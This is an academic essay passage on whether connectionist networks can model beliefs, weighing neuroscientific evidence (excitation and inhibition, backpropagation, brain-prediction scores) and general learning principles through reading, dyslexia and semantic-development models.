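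A network that became systematic without being trained to be would be a closer parallel to Copernicus. A language model that learns only to predict the next word might be an example. But it learns from sentences people wrote, which are already systematic, so its success would not explain where human systematicity comes from.

Some philosophers and psychologists have proposed that human thought acquires its systematicity from language in much the same way. Aizawa objects that if only language had parts that combine, there would be no reason for thought to be systematic too. A person might work out the grammar of "Mary loves John" and still be unable to think that Mary loves John. The objection is strong against anyone who treats thoughts as unstructured. It is weaker if learning a language changes how a person represents things, but defenders of the proposal would then have to describe that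 change and find evidence for it.

### From a mechanism to a belief

Suppose neuroscientists found groups of neurons that bind words to roles by tensor products, and the same mechanism explained how people see coloured shapes and why they sometimes confuse who did what. The mechanism would then be independently motivated, but this would not show that the pattern for "John loves Mary" was a belief. The same pattern could be active when someone believes that John loves Mary, fears it, or has just heard it in a song. To call the pattern a belief, we would need to know what the rest of the brain does with it.

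Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that showing that neurons form a connectionist network doesn't settle whether the mind is one at the psychological level, because a network of neurons could implement a classical system. Strong evidence about neural mechanisms can therefore be compatible with opposite views about beliefs.

Genetics went through both steps, decades apart. By the 1880s biologists could see chromosomes under the microscope, so they had excellent reason to believe in them, but this did not show that chromosomes carry the factors Mendel had posited. In 1902 and 1903 Walter Sutton pointed out that chromosomes come in pairs that separate when sperm and eggs form, just as Mendel's factors were supposed to do. In 1910 Thomas Hunt Morgan found that white eyes in fruit flies are inherited along with a particular chromosome. The identification was justified because chromosomes and factors behaved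 alike in detail. Identifying a pattern in a network with a belief requires the same kind of match, in which the pattern lasts as long as the belief does and changing the pattern changes what the believer goes on to infer and do.

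## Justifying network mechanisms by the brain

Neuroscience might supply the missing justification for a network's units. In 1998 Green concluded that, for the time being, networks could be serious theories of cognition only as literal models of the brain activity underlying it. A unit would then stand for a neuron, or perhaps a particular group of neurons, and nobody expects a single neuron to be a belief. But modellers would have to use "all and only" the principles known to be true of neurons.

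The "all" in this demand is unreasonable, because a model that included everything known about neurons would be almost as hard to understand as the brain. What is known also keeps changing. In 1986, Francis Crick and Chisato Asanuma summarised for network modellers what was known about the cortex, and *Open Questions About Computation in Cerebral Cortex* (Sejnowski, 1987), a companion chapter, covered what was not known. The "only" is more sensible if it means that a network's success should not depend on anything neurons cannot do.

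### Units that both excite and inhibit

Crick and Asanuma described five properties that units typically have but neurons rarely or never have, and two properties of neurons that units rarely have. Green thinks the most important mismatch is that a unit can excite some units and inhibit others, because its outgoing connections can have both positive and negative weights. Most neurons in the mammalian brain do only one or the other. The philosopher Paul Churchland, who wanted to replace talk of beliefs with descriptions of neural activity, conceded that networks need this mixture to work. He added that connections in networks change sign during learning, which connections between neurons do not seem to do.

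In 2001 Green went further and wrote that no mammalian neuron is known to send both excitatory and inhibitory signals. This is wrong, because cones in the retina use the same chemical to excite some of the cells they connect to and inhibit others. But the rule holds for the great majority of neurons in the cortex.

A small circuit can get around the rule. Suppose unit C excites E with a weight of 1.5 and inhibits another unit, F, with a weight of −0.8. The inhibitory connection can be replaced by an extra unit, I, which C excites with a weight of 1 and which inhibits F with a weight of −0.8. As long as activations are never negative, I has the same activation as C, so F receives the same input as before. C now only excites and I only inhibits. The circuit also allows C's total effect on F to change sign. If C also excites F directly with a weight of 0.3, and the route through I inhibits F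 with a strength of 0.5, the total effect is −0.2. Learning can move this total above or below zero by adjusting the two strengths, without changing the sign of either connection. The cortex has many cells that could serve as I, since roughly 15 to 20% of its neurons are inhibitory and most of these connect to nearby cells.

Green reported that networks without mixed signs typically fail to learn and generalise properly. The Toronto dissertation *Do Connectionist Networks Model Cognition?* (2004) describes simulations that "add back" neurological details. These networks performed considerably worse, and extra computing resources did not seem to solve the problem.

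In *Learning to live with Dale's principle* (2021), Jonathan Cornford and colleagues also found that networks learned poorly if the researchers simply made some units excitatory and the rest inhibitory. But the networks learned about as well as ordinary ones when each layer had a separate group of inhibitory units that received the same input as the excitatory units and damped them, as is common in the brain. The objection to mixed signs is therefore much weaker than it was in 1998, because a modeller who uses them for convenience can point to a more realistic design that learns about as well.

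Berkeley (1997), in *Some Myths of Connectionism*, lists further mismatches:

- The units in a network are usually all alike, but the neocortex alone has about twelve kinds of neuron.
- Each unit usually connects to every unit in the next layer, and nothing suggests that neurons do this.
- One unit can have a large effect on another, while a neuron typically moves another by only 1 to 5% of what it needs to fire.
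- Units send graded numbers, but neurons send spikes, whose pattern can depend on the type of neuron and its recent activity.

He also objected that networks learn their biases, although there was no evidence that neurons adjust their thresholds. That objection is out of date, since neuroscientists have found that experience changes how readily many neurons fire. Berkeley acknowledges that one could make a network more like a brain by replacing its parts with more realistic ones, and that there is no obvious way to do this with a symbolic program. This is an advantage of networks, but only if modellers make the replacements.

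### Could a brain learn by backpropagation?

Backpropagation is harder to reconcile with the brain. In Green's network of five units, it would adjust the weight from A to D by an amount proportional to

error at E × weight from D to E × activation of A

To adjust the connection from A to D, backpropagation uses the weight from D to E, which is 0.8. In a brain, that weight would be the strength of a connection at the far end of D's outgoing fibre, and neuroscientists know of no mechanism that would send this information back. Green therefore cites backpropagation as the classic example of something that no neuron is known to do.

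In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network may not need the exact number. They replaced the weights that carry the error backwards with fixed random ones, and the network still learned, because its forward weights gradually came to roughly match the random ones. The method did badly on large sets of photographs, but in 2019 Mohamed Akrout and colleagues used locally available signals to train the backward connections to match the forward ones, and their network did nearly as well on such a set as one trained with backpropagation.

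These results show that a brain could learn in a similar way, but not that any brain does. Valerio Francioni and colleagues provided some direct evidence in a study first released in 2023. Mice controlled a signal with the activity of a few neurons in the cortex, some of which raised the signal while others lowered it. The researchers found that the input branches of these two groups received different signals about how the task was going. Backpropagation and its relatives need a difference like this, which a single reward signal broadcast to every neuron would not produce. Many learning rules besides backpropagation would fit the finding.

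If a trained network is meant to model only an adult, so that how it got its weights does not matter, then the realism of the learning rule can no longer be a reason to believe in those weights. Berkeley, in *Connectionism Reconsidered*, uses multiplication to show why correct answers are not a sufficient reason either. One way to multiply 13 by 12 is to repeatedly halve the first number, ignoring remainders, and double the second, which gives the pairs 13 and 12, 6 and 24, 3 and 48, and 1 and 96. Adding the second numbers wherever the first is odd gives 12 + 48 + 96 = 156. Berkeley says that pocket calculators use this method. They give the same answers as people who learned long multiplication at school, but studying a calculator would teach us nothing about how those people multiply.

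Berkeley's own justification for such networks is that backpropagation might find the sort of solution that evolution found. Evolution tends to produce clumsy solutions that work, such as the giant panda's "thumb", which is an enlarged wrist bone. Scientists learn to prefer elegant solutions, but backpropagation isn't biased toward them. This argument isn't convincing, because a problem can have many clumsy solutions, and backpropagation and evolution could easily arrive at different ones. Berkeley's better suggestion is that if every network that learns a task becomes sensitive to the same properties of the input, researchers can test whether people are sensitive to them too.

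### Does a network have to be a literal model?

Most of Green's commentators looked for a less demanding standard. O'Brien (1998), in *The role of implementation in connectionist explanation*, appears to be an exception, since Goldsmith read him as favouring Green's recommendation. In contrast, Opie (1998), in *Connectionist modelling strategies*, appeals to idealisation, as described earlier, to argue that networks can explain cognition without being literal models of the brain. *From Implausible Artificial Neurons to Idealized Cognitive Models* (2022) also appeals to idealisation to make sense of how units differ from neurons.

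Green answers that modellers must eventually add back whatever they have idealised away. This is a fair test. A physicist who ignores air resistance can predict how long a pendulum takes to swing, and adding air resistance back improves the predictions by showing how the swings die down. If a network stopped working when its units became more like neurons, the original units would look more like something else than like simplified neurons. The dissertation's simulations seemed to show this, but Cornford's networks pass the test for excitation and inhibition. Modellers have to check each simplification separately.

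Goldsmith rejects the whole demand, relying on three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished. The computational level specifies what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level specifies the procedure it uses, and the implementational level specifies the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Goldsmith places network theories at the algorithmic level, so in his view they have no more need to mention neurons than symbolic theories do. In the study by Plaut and Shallice mentioned earlier, the network's reading errors depended on the patterns for word meanings having become stable attractors, and hardly at all on the details of the network's design. Activity that started near one of these patterns moved towards it.

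Research on the fruit fly shows how evidence from the brain can support a claim at this level. In the 1990s theorists proposed that an animal keeps track of which way it is facing with a ring of neurons, in which a single bump of activity is stable and moves around the ring as the animal turns. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman observed such a bump in a ring-shaped part of the fly's brain. Two years later, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to create a second bump, and the first one disappeared, as the theory implied. The theorists did not need to get every property of neurons right. However, their model is easier to check than most distributed networks because each of its units stands for a direction.

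French and Cleeremans (1999) complain that Green does not ask at what level a model applies. They expect modellers to settle the size, connections and learning rules of networks as they add more detailed constraints on what the networks do. Constraints on an undamaged network's behaviour cannot always determine its size, because splitting a unit into two half-strength copies leaves that behaviour the same. Damage can reveal the difference. When A and B are both on in Green's network, C contributes 1.2 to E's input and D contributes 0.48. Removing C leaves 0.48, so E turns off. If two half-strength copies replace C, removing one of them leaves 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08, and E stays on. French and Cleeremans are therefore right that constraints on function can help to determine a network's form, provided they include the effects of damaging particular parts. To apply such a constraint to people, one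 would need to know which parts of the brain correspond to the parts removed from the network.

A connectionist can also say that a unit stands for a whole assembly of neurons, which could do things that no single neuron does. Green replies that the same argument would justify symbolic programs equally well. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that a few idealised neurons can compute functions such as "and" and "not", so an assembly of neurons could carry out a symbolic rule too.

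Green is right about anyone who claims only that some assembly could do the job. But if a modeller says which neurons make up the assembly, the claim can be tested. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) argues that a system carries out a computation only if, roughly, changes to the system's parts have the effects that the computation predicts. If two neurons together play the part of unit C, for example, silencing both must have the effect that removing C has in the model. The same standard applies to a symbolic rule, but the two claims may not be equally well supported. Anatomists have found many inhibitory neurons that relay signals, whereas nobody has identified an assembly that carries out ATTACH-NOUN.

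### Predicting brain activity from a network

Neuroscientists now usually compare networks with brains statistically, without first deciding which unit corresponds to which neuron. They show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to people or animals, and record the activity of both. For each neuron, or each small region in a brain scan, they then fit a regression:

predicted response = constant + (weight 1 × activity of unit 1) + (weight 2 × activity of unit 2) + ...

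Researchers fit the weights on some of the pictures or sentences and test the predictions on the rest. Because brain recordings are noisy, they often report how much of the explainable variance the network predicts. The explainable variance is the part that recurs when they repeat the measurement. If half the variance is explainable and the predictions correlate with the responses at 0.5, the network predicts 0.5² ÷ 0.5, or 50%, of the explainable variance. High percentages can be misleading when recordings are very noisy. If only a tenth of the variance is explainable, a correlation of 0.32 gives a score of about 100%.

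In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues applied this method to a network trained to recognise objects. Its top layer predicted about half of the explainable variance in neural responses in a high-level visual area of the monkey brain, although nobody had trained the network on brain data. This is a form of independent motivation, because the designers chose the network's features for recognising objects, and those features then also predicted neural responses. However, Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 vision models in 2024 and found that, as models and training sets grew, the models' behaviour kept becoming more like people's but their match to neural activity levelled off.

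The headline results for language are higher. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models, and the best predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance in people's brain responses to sentences in some data sets. In 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues reported a harder test. They used a regression to relate a GPT-family model to brain responses to 1,000 sentences, then used it to find new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak activity in the brain's language areas. The sentences had the predicted effects in new participants, which is impressive evidence that the model carries information relevant to those areas.

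### What a high score leaves open

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues argue that good predictions of this kind are poor evidence that a network sees as people do. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture go together, since things shaped like cats usually have fur. A network that responds only to fur could predict the activity of neurons that respond only to the shape of a cat. An experimenter has to vary shape and texture separately to find out which one the network uses. Robert Geirhos and colleagues did this in 2019 with pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People went by shape about 96% of the time, while a standard network did so about 22% of the time.

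Some much larger networks now favour shape nearly as strongly as people do, so this difference was not permanent. But the methodological criticism still holds, because it took a controlled experiment to find the difference. Colin Conwell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 after comparing 224 vision models with human brain scans. Networks with very different designs and training goals predicted the scans almost equally well, and the researchers suggested that the standard methods may be too flexible to tell the networks apart.

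For language, the problem may be worse. In the data set behind the most striking result, people read short passages. Some studies randomly split individual sentences between fitting and testing, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both. Signals in a brain scanner change slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar recordings whatever their content. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a trivial model based only on which sentences were close together in time predicted these recordings better than the language models did.

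They then kept neighbouring sentences together when dividing the data. Language models with random, untrained weights had seemed surprisingly good at predicting brain activity, but under this stricter test they predicted nothing beyond what a sentence's length and its position in the passage already predicted. Those two features, together with the meanings of individual words, could explain most of what a trained model predicted. In 2025 Hadidi and colleagues extended the criticism in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains Emerge From Fragile Methods and Overlooked Confounds*. The results that depend on the random division should carry little weight. Tuckute's experiment is better evidence because it predicted the effects of new sentences on new people, though simple properties, such as how surprising a sentence is, may account for much of its success.

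Even a genuine score of 100% would not answer Green's question about unit 123. Suppose a neuron's response always equals the activity of one unit. If we rotate the network's code by 45 degrees, the response becomes a weighted sum of two units, and the regression still predicts it perfectly. The score can therefore show that a layer and a brain area carry similar information, but not that any unit stands for a neuron. In 2024, Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues used measures that do change when the code is rotated, and found that brains and trained networks tend to favour some of the same directions in vision and hearing. Such evidence could justify individual units, although it concerns perception and not beliefs.

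The language results may not concern beliefs either. In a 2025 study, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues compared language models with the brain's language areas at 34 stages of the models' training. The match followed the models' grasp of grammar more closely than their knowledge of the world or their ability to reason. If that is right, a match to these areas is unlikely to reveal beliefs such as the belief that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

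### A network with a unit for every neuron

Researchers have come close to building the kind of network that Green asked for. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fruit fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 units and about 50 million connections. Each unit represents a particular neuron that anatomists have mapped, and sends spikes that excite or inhibit other units, depending on the chemical its neuron is thought to release. The researchers took the connections from the map instead of training the network. When they activated the units for neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted other neurons that respond to taste and that the fly needs to start feeding. They also tested some of the model's predictions by activating neurons in living flies.

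The model is still greatly simplified, but each of its units represents a particular neuron in the fly. That neuron's existence justifies including the unit, and the number of units is based on the fly's brain rather than the modellers' convenience.

Yet the model does not settle whether a hungry fly wants sugar. It shows how activity spreads from the neurons that detect sugar to those that extend the mouthparts, and people can accept all of it whether they think flies have desires or only reflexes. Similarly, an equally accurate model of Henry's brain would include whatever neural activity makes him look for his keys in the refrigerator, and every unit in it would be justified. We would still have to work out which patterns of activity, if any, are his belief that the keys are there.

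## Justifying network mechanisms by general principles of learning

Connectionists who cannot say which neurons a unit stands for may still have good reason to believe in a network's mechanisms. If the same few principles explained how people read aloud, what mistakes they make after a brain injury, and in what order children learn about animals and plants, each set of findings would support the principles independently. Seidenberg wanted this kind of support when he asked for concepts that are not specific to one task. The principles connectionists cite most often are that representations are distributed, learning changes weights gradually to reduce errors, and activity settles into stable states.

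McClelland (1988), in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, describes connectionism as a set of general principles and guidelines that only weakly constrain particular models. He also mentions that one could build a conventional computer out of units and connections. Units and connections therefore rule out almost nothing by themselves, so any explanation has to come from the principles. But every model combines these principles with assumptions about its particular task, so when a model succeeds, we need to ask whether the principles or the assumptions explain its success.

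### Reading without rules or a mental dictionary

Seidenberg and McClelland meant their 1989 reading model to replace the mental dictionary and spelling rules of the traditional account with a single process. Coltheart had claimed that no single procedure could read both "pint" and an invented word such as "zint" correctly. Seidenberg and McClelland's network had one layer of hidden units between spelling and sound, and they trained it by backpropagation on nearly 2,900 one-syllable words.

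Its main success concerned irregular words. People read rare irregular words such as "pint" slowly, but they read common ones such as "have" almost as fast as regular words. The irregularity delay described earlier gets this wrong, because it slows every irregular word equally. The network got it right, and David Plaut and colleagues explained why in 1996. Training on a word strengthens the connections that produce its pronunciation. Training on similar words strengthens them further if those words sound alike ("mint" and "hint") and works against them if they don't ("pint" and "mint"). An output unit adds up these effects and turns the total into an activation:

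activation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

This function is S-shaped, so it flattens out as the activation approaches 1. Some invented numbers show the consequence:

| Word | Effect of its own training | Effect of similar words | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made (common, regular) | 3 | +1 | 4 | 0.98 |
| have (common, irregular) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| mint (rare, regular) | 1.5 | +1 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
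| pint (rare, irregular) | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

Irregularity lowers the output by 0.10 for a common word and 0.30 for a rare word, although it reduces both totals by the same amount. This difference follows from gradual learning in shared weights and a function that modellers use in networks of all kinds, so nobody had to add a component for irregular words.

Seidenberg and McClelland had claimed some success with invented words, because the network's errors were larger for the ones that people find harder. In 1990 Derek Besner and colleagues applied a stricter test by checking whether the network activated the right output units. It pronounced only 50 to 60% of invented words correctly, compared with around 90% for people. Besner's group concluded that the network modelled, at best, the dictionary half of the traditional account.

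Seidenberg and McClelland blamed the limited training vocabulary and the way they had coded letters and sounds. Andrews, in *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us*, considers the vocabulary an unlikely cause, since later models learned to read invented words from essentially the same list. The coding is a more likely cause. It represented letters in groups of three, so the "m" in "mint" was grouped with "i" and the "m" in "mad" with "a". What the network learned about "m" in one group did not reliably carry over to others.

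Plaut and McClelland (1993), in *Generalization with Componential Attractors*, replaced this code with one unit for each letter or letter group, such as "ea", in each position, and did the same for sounds. Every word that began with "m" therefore used the same unit for that letter. They also added connections that let activity settle into stable states. The new network read invented words well, which they attributed mostly to the stable states. Andrews objected that the new codes might fully explain the result, because they build in the same parts of words that symbolic models use.

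The 1996 paper by Plaut and colleagues largely resolves this in her favour. One of its networks used the new codes but lacked the connections it would need to settle. It gave the regular pronunciation to 98% of invented words that resemble only regular words, compared with 94% for people, and to 72% of those that resemble some irregular words, compared with 78% for people. Settling was therefore not needed to pronounce invented words about as people do.

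There are independent reasons to believe in the new codes, although the repair looks ad hoc because the modellers made it after the old codes had failed. When people accidentally swap sounds, as in "queer old dean" for "dear old queen", they nearly always exchange sounds from the same position in the syllable, which suggests that speakers represent separate sounds by position. In 2000 Arnaud Rey, Johannes Ziegler and Arthur Jacobs reported that readers take longer to spot the letter "a" in "beach", where it is part of "ea", than in "place". This suggests that readers treat "ea" as a unit.

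The codes are therefore reasonable, but this gives the general principles little support. With the old codes, a network that used distributed representation and learned gradually from error still read invented words poorly. The principles explain why irregularity matters most for rare words, but success with invented words depends on assumptions about letters and sounds.

### Does the network have one route or two?

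Coltheart also objected that a modeller decides how many layers a network has and how they connect, but training determines how the network divides up the work. A network with one hidden layer might use some hidden units as entries for irregular words and the rest for general spelling patterns, in which case it would have two routes after all. Plaut and McClelland looked for hidden units that specialised in irregular words and found none. Coltheart replied that they had chosen to use 100 hidden units, although the training set contained about 700 irregular words. With more hidden units, the result might have been different.

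That is a fair criticism of the conclusion that people have a single route. However, the network was a counterexample to his claim that a single procedure could not read both kinds of word, and he accepted that such a counterexample would make the dispute empirical.

Some of the evidence comes from surface dyslexia, a disorder in which people read invented words well but may pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint". Damage to the 1996 network did not reproduce the severe cases. Plaut and colleagues then trained a version that also received support from word meanings, and when they removed this support, the network made the same kind of mistake as the patients. People need a path from meaning to speech to talk, so there was an independent reason to include one. In 2007 Anna Woollams and colleagues studied a large group of patients who were losing their knowledge of word meanings, and found that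 their reading of irregular words declined along with that knowledge.

This is good evidence for the path, but it also means that Seidenberg and McClelland's claim about a single process had to change. The revised account has two routes, although neither contains rules or an entry for each word.

### Why "river" becomes "ocean"

People with deep dyslexia, another reading disorder that follows brain damage, may read "river" as "ocean". They also confuse words that look alike, such as "scandal" and "sandals", find "table" easier to read than "justice", and cannot read invented words. Some errors seem to combine two steps, as when one patient read "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony".

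These symptoms nearly always occur together, which is puzzling. Perhaps several separate parts of the reading system lie close together in the brain, so a stroke tends to damage them all. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice proposed a different explanation, based on a network they had trained to turn the spellings of 40 words into patterns of semantic features. Removing units or connections at any one place in the network led to both errors of meaning and visual errors.

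The explanation depends on attractors, the stable patterns that nearby patterns of activity move towards. A single unit that feeds back on itself can show how this works. Suppose its activation changes at each step by the rule

new activation = old activation + 0.5 × (old activation − old activation³)

Starting from 0.2, the activation goes to 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80 and 0.94, then approaches 1. Any positive start leads to 1, and any slightly negative start leads to −1. Suppose 1 means "river", −1 means "ocean", and the spelling of "river" starts the unit at 0.2. If damage lowers the start to −0.1, the unit goes to −1, and the network produces "ocean". Without the feedback, the unit would stay at −0.1, which doesn't mean anything. Slight damage to a network with attractors can thus make it produce a complete but wrong word.

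A network with many units has room for many attractors. Words with similar meanings have attractors near one another, so damage can easily cause the network to settle into the wrong one. Words that look alike tend to start near one another, because a network usually responds to similar inputs in similar ways. "Cat" and "cot" can start on opposite sides of the boundary between their attractors and still reach their very different meanings, but a small shift sends "cat" to the meaning of "cot". The same damage therefore produces confusions between words with similar meanings and between words that look alike.

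### Which details matter

Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, tested which features of Hinton and Shallice's network were responsible for the result. They changed the number and arrangement of units and connections, and they trained some networks by a different procedure. Hinton and Shallice had checked whether the final pattern was close enough to a word's meaning, but some of the new networks had to produce the sounds of a word instead. The errors persisted despite these changes, and the feature the networks shared was stable attractors for word meanings.

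Plaut and Shallice found out which details were optional by changing them, and left those details out of the explanation. This answers Green's complaint about optional details better than Goldsmith's point that theories appear in articles. Their claim that readers have attractors for meanings doesn't imply any particular number of units. An earlier network that Hinton built with Terrence Sejnowski had 20 intermediate units, and removing one made only about 1.4% of its responses wrong on average. Explaining a patient's errors doesn't require saying what such a unit stands for.

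However, varying the details is a limited method. Plaut and Shallice list distributed representations, gradual learning from error, and attractors among the properties responsible for the errors. If every network in a study has a property, the study cannot show whether that property is necessary. The errors might also appear in a very different system that nobody has tried.

Healthy readers provide further evidence for attractors. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that people make both visual errors and errors of meaning when they try to recognise degraded words. An undamaged network with attractors makes the same mixture of errors when its input is degraded. Modellers had introduced attractors to explain the effects of brain damage, so this match with healthy readers gives attractors independent support, which the irregularity delay lacked.

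To reproduce the advantage of concrete words, Plaut and Shallice also had to assume that words like "table" have more semantic features than words like "justice", which made the concrete words' attractors stronger. This assumption has some independent support, since Gregory Jones found in 1985 that people think it easier to state facts about concrete things. Most kinds of damage then affected abstract words more. But severe damage to the connections that maintain the attractors affected concrete words more, because they depended more on those connections. One known patient, CAV, did read abstract words better than concrete ones. A single patient is weak evidence, but the modellers had not designed the network to produce this reversal.

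At least three other patients fit the attractor account less well, because they made errors of meaning but few or no visual errors. They made the same errors of meaning in other tasks that required speech, which suggests that the damage lay between meaning and sound, after the stage that processes spelling. On the attractor account, damage there should cause few visual errors. This explanation is legitimate because the evidence about where the damage lay comes from tasks other than reading.

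### Broad categories before narrow ones

Running a network can show how it behaves without explaining why. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) offers equations to explain the behavior of a network of the kind that Rogers and McClelland (2007) describe in a summary of their book *Semantic Cognition*. The network learned facts about eight plants and animals. Given "canary" and "can", for example, it had to turn on "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". During training, the patterns in a hidden layer first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one bird from another.

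That network is hard to analyse because its units use an S-shaped function. Saxe and colleagues studied a simpler network with a layer of hidden units, in which every unit just adds up its weighted inputs. Each item has its own input unit, each property has an output unit, and the weights start small and change slowly. They used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to divide the table of items and properties into independent dimensions. One dimension might separate animals from plants, and another birds from fish. Each dimension has a strength, s, which measures how much of the table it accounts for.

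Suppose there are three animals and three plants. The animals share five properties, such as moving and breathing, and each has one property of its own. The plants share five other properties and also have one each. The strength of the dimension for animals as a group is

√(own properties + members × shared properties) = √(1 + 3 × 5) = 4

and the strength of each dimension that separates one animal from another is √1 = 1. The broad category is stronger because many properties go together across several animals.

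Now let a be how much of a dimension the network has learned so far, so that a starts near zero and ends at s. It changes at the rate

2a(s − a) ÷ τ

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. Learning slows down as a approaches s, because there is less error left to correct. It is also slow when a is small, since a change in one layer of weights has little effect until the other layer passes it on. Starting from a small value a0, the solution is

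a(t) = s × exp(2st/τ) ÷ (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a0)

The network has learned half of a dimension when a = s/2, and solving for t gives

t = (τ ÷ 2s) × ln(s/a0 − 1)

With a0 = 0.01, this is 0.75τ for the broad dimension and 2.30τ for the narrow ones. The network therefore learns what animals have in common well before it learns how they differ.

One can also calculate the network's answer to a particular question. Suppose that, in this example, only the canary can fly. The network's output for "a salmon can fly" is then one-twelfth of *a* for the broad dimension minus one-third of *a* for the narrow ones.

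| Time | Broad dimension learned | Narrow dimensions learned | Output for "a salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 12% | 3% | 0.03 |
| 1τ | 88% | 7% | 0.27 |
| 2τ | 100% | 36% | 0.21 |
| 3τ | 100% | 80% | 0.07 |

The correct output is 0. For a while, the network partly treats flying as something that animals do, although it has never received an example of a flying salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who say that worms have bones, which they can't have learned from experience with worms.

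These results depend on depth. In a network with a single layer of weights, every dimension reaches half its final strength at about 0.69τ, whatever that strength is, and the output for the flying salmon never rises. The theory therefore attributes both the stages and the temporary mistakes to the hidden layer, which a modeller would want for other reasons.

### Comparing the theory with children

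Infants seem to distinguish animals from vehicles before they distinguish many kinds of animal, as the theory implies. Children also become more selective with age about how far to extend a new fact. A young child who learns something new about a pine may apply it to plants in general, while an older child may apply it only to other trees. In the network, this happens because the hidden patterns for different items start out alike and gradually become more different.

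However, Paul Quinn and colleagues found in 1993 that infants three or four months old could distinguish pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Rogers and McClelland separate this sensitivity to appearance from concepts, which concern properties that aren't visible at the moment. The distinction is reasonable, but researchers would have to decide before seeing the results which tests measure concepts. Otherwise, defenders of the theory could dismiss any early success with a narrow category as mere sensitivity to appearance.

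Naming is another problem, because children usually learn the word "dog" before "animal" or "poodle". Saxe and colleagues concede that for data with a simple tree structure, their theory always favours the broadest category. They show that it can favour the middle level if categories at that level are especially unlike one another. This explanation is ad hoc unless someone measures the properties of real animals and shows that they have this structure. The same measurements should then predict which names children find easiest.

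Later research on nonlinear networks supports part of the theory. Dimitris Kalimeris and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained to classify images first learn a nearly linear rule and add more complex distinctions later. In 2022 Saxe, Shagun Sodhani and Sam Jay Lewallen extended the equations to networks in which the input determines which paths are active. The paths in these networks compete to reduce the error, and those that many inputs share tend to learn fastest. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies a related idea to language models and attributes the hierarchical arrangement of their concepts to the way words occur together in text.

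But this order of learning does not hold for every network. Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach showed in 2019 that networks with large enough starting weights can learn a task while their internal representations hardly change. Small starting weights are therefore a substantive assumption, and they also affect whether two networks end up alike. Saxe and colleagues found that networks that start with small weights and learn the same facts develop different individual units but nearly identical similarities between items. Canary and salmon, for example, are about as close in one network as in another. Networks that start with large weights may not share those similarities. For Green's question, this means the theory predicts the pattern of similarities in the hidden layer but nothing about unit 123.

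### Is a trained network a theory?

In *Networks and Theories* (1991), Michael McCloskey argued that a network is neither a theory nor a simulation of one, although it may help someone develop a theory. His main example was Seidenberg and McClelland's reading model. Its makers could describe in detail the training that gave the network its abilities, but they could not say what it had learned about English spelling or how it used that knowledge to read a particular word.

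The objection was sound when the analysis of networks had barely begun, but it doesn't apply equally to all the cases above. Plaut and Shallice's explanation of reading errors would make sense to someone who had never run their program. The equations for learning about animals and plants go further. They predict what a network will do at each stage of training, and one can test them without the network that inspired them. In both cases the network helped produce a theory, much as McCloskey recommended.

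As described earlier, McCloskey compared networks with laboratory animals, and Green replied that networks lack the ancestry that rats share with people. Shared ancestry is one reason to expect the same laws of conditioning to apply to rats and people, but there can be other reasons to expect shared laws. Engineers can learn about aeroplanes from small models in wind tunnels only because the same equations describe the flow of air around both.

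The best-known law of conditioning also applies to networks. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise predicts a shock, and then presented the noise together with a light before each shock. The rats learned little about the light. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 with a rule that is essentially the delta rule. The noise already predicts the shock fully, so the desired activation minus the actual activation is 1 − 1 = 0, and the weight from the light does not change. People often show the same effect, for example when they learn which foods cause an allergy. This gives learning from error considerable independent support and meets Green's demand for a relevant similarity between networks, rats and people.

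However, it does so only for networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. The stages in learning about animals need a second layer, and Kamin's experiment does not show how a brain would train one. A modeller who appeals to the delta rule to justify a deep network therefore has evidence for only part of it.

### Can general principles be wrong?

If the principles could explain any result, their success in several domains would mean little. Plaut and McClelland (2000) argue in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations* that these principles constrain a modeller more than hand-made units do. People recognise words learned early in life faster than words learned later. The psychologist Mike Page had proposed a network with one unit per word that would show this effect, but only with three additional assumptions. Without them, it might show no effect, so a model of this type could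 accommodate either result. In networks that learn gradually from error, the effect appears without being added, because early words shape the weights while the weights are still easy to change. Evidence that people show no such effect would have counted against those networks.

The principles sometimes fail. In 1989 McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on sums that add one, then on sums that add two. As it learned the second set, it quickly lost the first, whereas children who learn to add two do not forget how to add one. Networks avoid this loss if training mixes old and new examples and changes the weights slowly, but then they can't learn an arbitrary fact from a single example.

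In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain's outer layer, the neocortex, learns slowly as these networks do, while a second system in the hippocampus stores new experiences at once and replays them for the neocortex to learn from. There was already independent evidence for a second system, which makes the proposal look less like a way to rescue the principles. After surgeons removed much of his hippocampus in 1953, Henry Molaison could hardly form new memories of facts or events, although he kept many from his childhood and could still gradually learn new skills. Plaut and McClelland point out that if Page were right and the neocortex could learn quickly without losing anything, the existence of two systems would be unexplained.

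### Whether beliefs appear among the principles

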